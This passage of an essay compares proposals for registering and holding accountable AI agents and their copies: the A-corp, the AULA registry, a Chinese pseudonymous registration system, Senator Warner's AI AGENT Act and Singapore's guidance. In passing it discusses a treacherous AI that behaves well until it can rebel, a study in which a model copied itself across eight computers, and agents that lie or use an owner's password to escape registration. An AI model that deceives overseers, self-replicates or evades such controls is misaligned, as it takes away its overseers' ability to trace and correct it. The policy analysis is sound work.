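*p* × min(*H*, *K*) > *G*.

A 20% chance of having to pay Ben €9,000 is an expected penalty of €1,800, more than the €1,200 the company would gain from a shortcut. But the company has only €5,000 to lose, which reduces the expected penalty to €1,000 and makes the shortcut profitable. Ana could weaken the deterrent further by dividing the €5,000 among 12 companies, one for each copy. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage this, but high costs would also burden honest small owners.

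The last step relies on badly run companies failing, and some of them will hurt people first. Others may survive because nobody traces the harm to them. If Ana's company fails, she can start a new one with the same model and the same faults. Arbel and colleagues expect users to learn which models manage companies well, which should help if the failures become public.

They also offer an online simulation in which readers can change the expected payoffs and see how language models adapt. The simulation is relevant to whether agents respond to incentives, but it doesn't test whether a group of copies, given a shared budget, would organize itself into a unit with coherent goals.

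### Feelings, treachery and power

Arbel and colleagues argue that a penalty can work on an AI agent if the agent's behaviour is predictable. If an agent changes course when an obstacle makes its goal harder to reach, a fine can be one more obstacle. This answers critics who would say that the A-corp treats software as if it were human, since people avoid penalties because they fear pain or loss, and an AI agent may feel neither. However, the agent's behaviour still has to be stable enough for a court to predict what a fine will do.

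Another fear is that an AI might behave well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly, and that an A-corp would help it collect the resources it needs. Arbel and colleagues reply that a misaligned AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts can see and confiscate what an A-corp owns. They add that a lawful way to prosper would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps that profit from trade would have reason to resist a rebel. They don't present this as a complete solution. Confiscation works only while the authorities are stronger than the AI, and a treacherous AI would wait until they no longer were. Other A-corps are also a weak safeguard if many run on the same model.

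Finally, successful A-corps might come to own much of the economy and leave people with little power. Arbel and colleagues respond that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to a few AI companies instead. They suggest that governments could tax A-corps and share the money, and that voters could ban AI from critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only after it had earned a good record. The comparison with AI companies is fair, but these remedies require voters to keep control of governments after much of the wealth has moved elsewhere. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms altogether, mainly because they would be useful to criminals.

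### An entry for every copy

Agents and their copies can be registered without creating a new kind of company. In the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, existing people and companies keep all the legal duties. A register records which agents act for them and gives every copy its own entry under the agent that created it.

Ana would set the rules for copying before the first copy starts. They would state:

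- whether an agent may copy itself, and for what purpose
- how many copies it may create, and whether those may create more
- which models and computers the copies may use
- how much each copy may spend
- when each copy's credential expires.

Software attached to each agent checks these rules before copying begins. It also blocks requests from unregistered copies, so a registered agent can't use one to get around its limits.

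Some limits cover the whole group. A shared spending limit would keep Ana's 12 copies from overspending one hotel budget, if the software reserved the money before each payment. Ana could also limit how many questions the group may send her. If the copies exceeded that number, the software would restrict their work or suspend further copying until she caught up. A copy couldn't approve a request from a copy it had created.

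Airlines, banks and other services would enforce the system by refusing unregistered copies. When copy 7 tried to book a seat, the airline's software would trace its credential back to Ana and reject the credential if it had expired or gave copy 7 more authority than its creator had. One airline could adopt this rule without waiting for a law or other airlines. For leased copies, a contract attached to their registry entries could state whether Ana or company A was responsible for each kind of act.

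Blycha and colleagues describe AULA's protective effects as design claims. They are comparing simulated agents with and without AULA on a supercomputer, but have not yet published the results. They also have not completed a formal account of the attacks AULA should withstand. The company Nooriam developed and maintains two of AULA's main protocols, so governments would need to ensure the register didn't depend on one supplier.

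### Copies that never register

A register has the least effect on the copies that most need control. Blycha and colleagues cite a study by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself across a small network. The researchers had made the computers trivial to break into, and the model reached all eight in four of five trials. Each generation of copies left notes for the next, and later generations got better at setting up the model on new machines.

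AULA would not stop such a model from spreading, but its copies would find it harder to buy computing power or sell their work because registered services would turn them away. This protection grows as more services take part. If nine of ten hotels refused unregistered copies, the tenth could gain business by accepting them.

And if an unregistered copy logs in with Ana's password, the airline may never realise that it should ask for a registration.

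Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary registration to fail in several situations. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its registration first. Some agents will lie, some businesses will prefer anonymous customers, and others will avoid asking because checks cost money. They want the law eventually to require agents to present credentials and businesses to check them. Businesses that failed to check could share liability for any resulting harm. A narrower version of the requirement would cover only areas such as finance and health care.

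The register can show who authorised a copy from the start only if Ana registers the copy when she creates it. If she waits a year, the register can't show who authorised what the copy did in that time.

### Who can learn the owner's name?

A register that named Ana as the owner of every copy would add to the privacy risk that full logs already create.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese national system that separates the owner's identity from the agent's registration. If Ana used it, it would work roughly like this:

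1. The Ministry of Public Security verifies who she is.
2. She registers her agent's public key with a service under the State Information Center, another government body. The centre can link the agent to a pseudonym but doesn't know Ana's name.
3. The agent proves to an airline that a verified person or organisation stands behind it, without revealing which one.
4. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can require the centre to reveal the pseudonym and the ministry to reveal whose it is.

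Neither body alone can identify Ana. However, the barrier between them is organisational, not mathematical, so a state that can compel both can identify any owner, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that forcing two agencies to cooperate at least leaves a record in both. Whether that record would restrain an improper search depends on the courts and on how independent the agencies are.

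The airline can also recognise the same agent each time it returns, even without knowing its owner. And the owner on record may only have lent his identity to somebody else.

The system is less precise than AULA about copies. Each agent normally needs a separate registration, but subagents that share their parent's connection to the system inherit its link to the owner. A legal authority could trace such a subagent's purchase to Ana, but might need her records to find out which subagent made it.

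An employee of the State Information Center, one of the organisations behind the system, co-wrote the paper. The paper was written before the public launch, which was planned for the third quarter of 2026, and it reports no results from actual use.

| Proposal | What gets an entry | Who can connect it to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Instance identifiers | A single running instance | Depends on the information attached to the identifier |
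| A-corp | The company, however many copies it runs | The registry, and investigators when needed |
| AULA | Each agent, and each copy under its parent | Services that deal with it, though the public record omits names |
| Chinese system | Each agent, while some subagents share their parent's link | A legal authority that obtains information from both agencies |

Arbel and colleagues compare their version to a credit card, which a shop can accept without learning everything the bank knows about the customer. But they also want changes in an A-corp's ownership to be recorded publicly, as with land. A hotel could then look up the owner unless the register restricted searches.

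He and colleagues suggest choosing a system according to whether private companies or the state pose the greater threat to the owner. A shopkeeper who fears that a marketplace will exploit her data might prefer the Chinese arrangement, while a journalist investigating the government would have good reason not to.

### Registration fees and delays

A fee of €1 per copy would hardly matter for Ana's 20 copies, but someone who starts 300 subagents for a single task would pay €300. Checks also take time, about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds each, Arbel and colleagues expect. If a job had 4,000 steps in a row and each needed a 0.3-second check, it would take 20 minutes longer.

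A sensible compromise would be to require separate entries only for copies that can spend money, sign contracts or send messages to outsiders. A copy that only reads web pages and reports to its parent could share the parent's entry. Ana would still need her own records to trace that copy's mistakes, but the airline would never deal with the copy directly.

### The right to bring your own agent

A service that can refuse unregistered copies can also refuse agents for reasons of its own. An online shop might accept only its own assistant, which never mentions that a rival is cheaper, and call this restriction a security measure. People who lack accepted identity documents, or who use agents from small developers, could also be shut out.

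Supporters of delegation rights want customers to be able to choose an agent and have services treat its requests like the customer's own. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) argues that truly independent agents could be a counterweight to large platforms. They could find better deals, check facts and help people avoid designs that push them into choices they don't want.

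Banks and shops have good reasons to refuse some agents, because they can't see what a customer authorised. Registration could meet that concern without letting them control which agent a customer uses. If an independent registry accepted any agent that met published requirements, a service could reject an agent because its credential had expired, but not because a competitor made it. Blycha and colleagues also want the registry to be independent of every company that supplies or uses agents. The requirements would have to be cheap enough for small developers to meet, or registration would become another way to keep them out.

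As with caps on requests, the right should belong to the customer, so that sending 12 copies brings no more than sending one.

### Senator Warner's bill and Singapore's guidance

A bill in the US Congress would create a right of this kind. Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act for public comment on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists him as the bill's only sponsor. The bill then went to the Senate's commerce committee.

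The June draft would let individuals choose AI agents to act for them online, according to DLA Piper (2026). Platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to provide an interface that lets these agents act on fair and equal terms. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* lists the services covered as social media, e-commerce, personal finance and AI. A large online marketplace would probably have to admit a customer's agent, but a small Lisbon hotel would not have to.

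The Federal Trade Commission would write the detailed rules and enforce them. CyberScoop reports that the draft would also create a list of agent providers, and users could choose one from it that met the commission's security and identity standards.

Under the July bill, NIST would also identify or develop standards for granting and withdrawing an agent's authority, and for verifying its identity, registration status and actions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The firm lists liability for mistakes among the open questions.

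These duties fall on platforms and agent providers, not on individual copies. If one provider ran 12 copies for the same customer, a platform would need to know whether it had to admit all 12 or could limit them to one request at a time. The commission's rules or NIST's standards could settle that. The bill might not help Company A, because the draft gives the right to individuals.

Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance instead of a new law. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to assess and limit the risks before they deploy an agent, make particular people accountable for it, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. The framework doesn't create a register, so an organisation that follows it still has to decide whether 20 copies of one agent need one entry in its records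 or 20.
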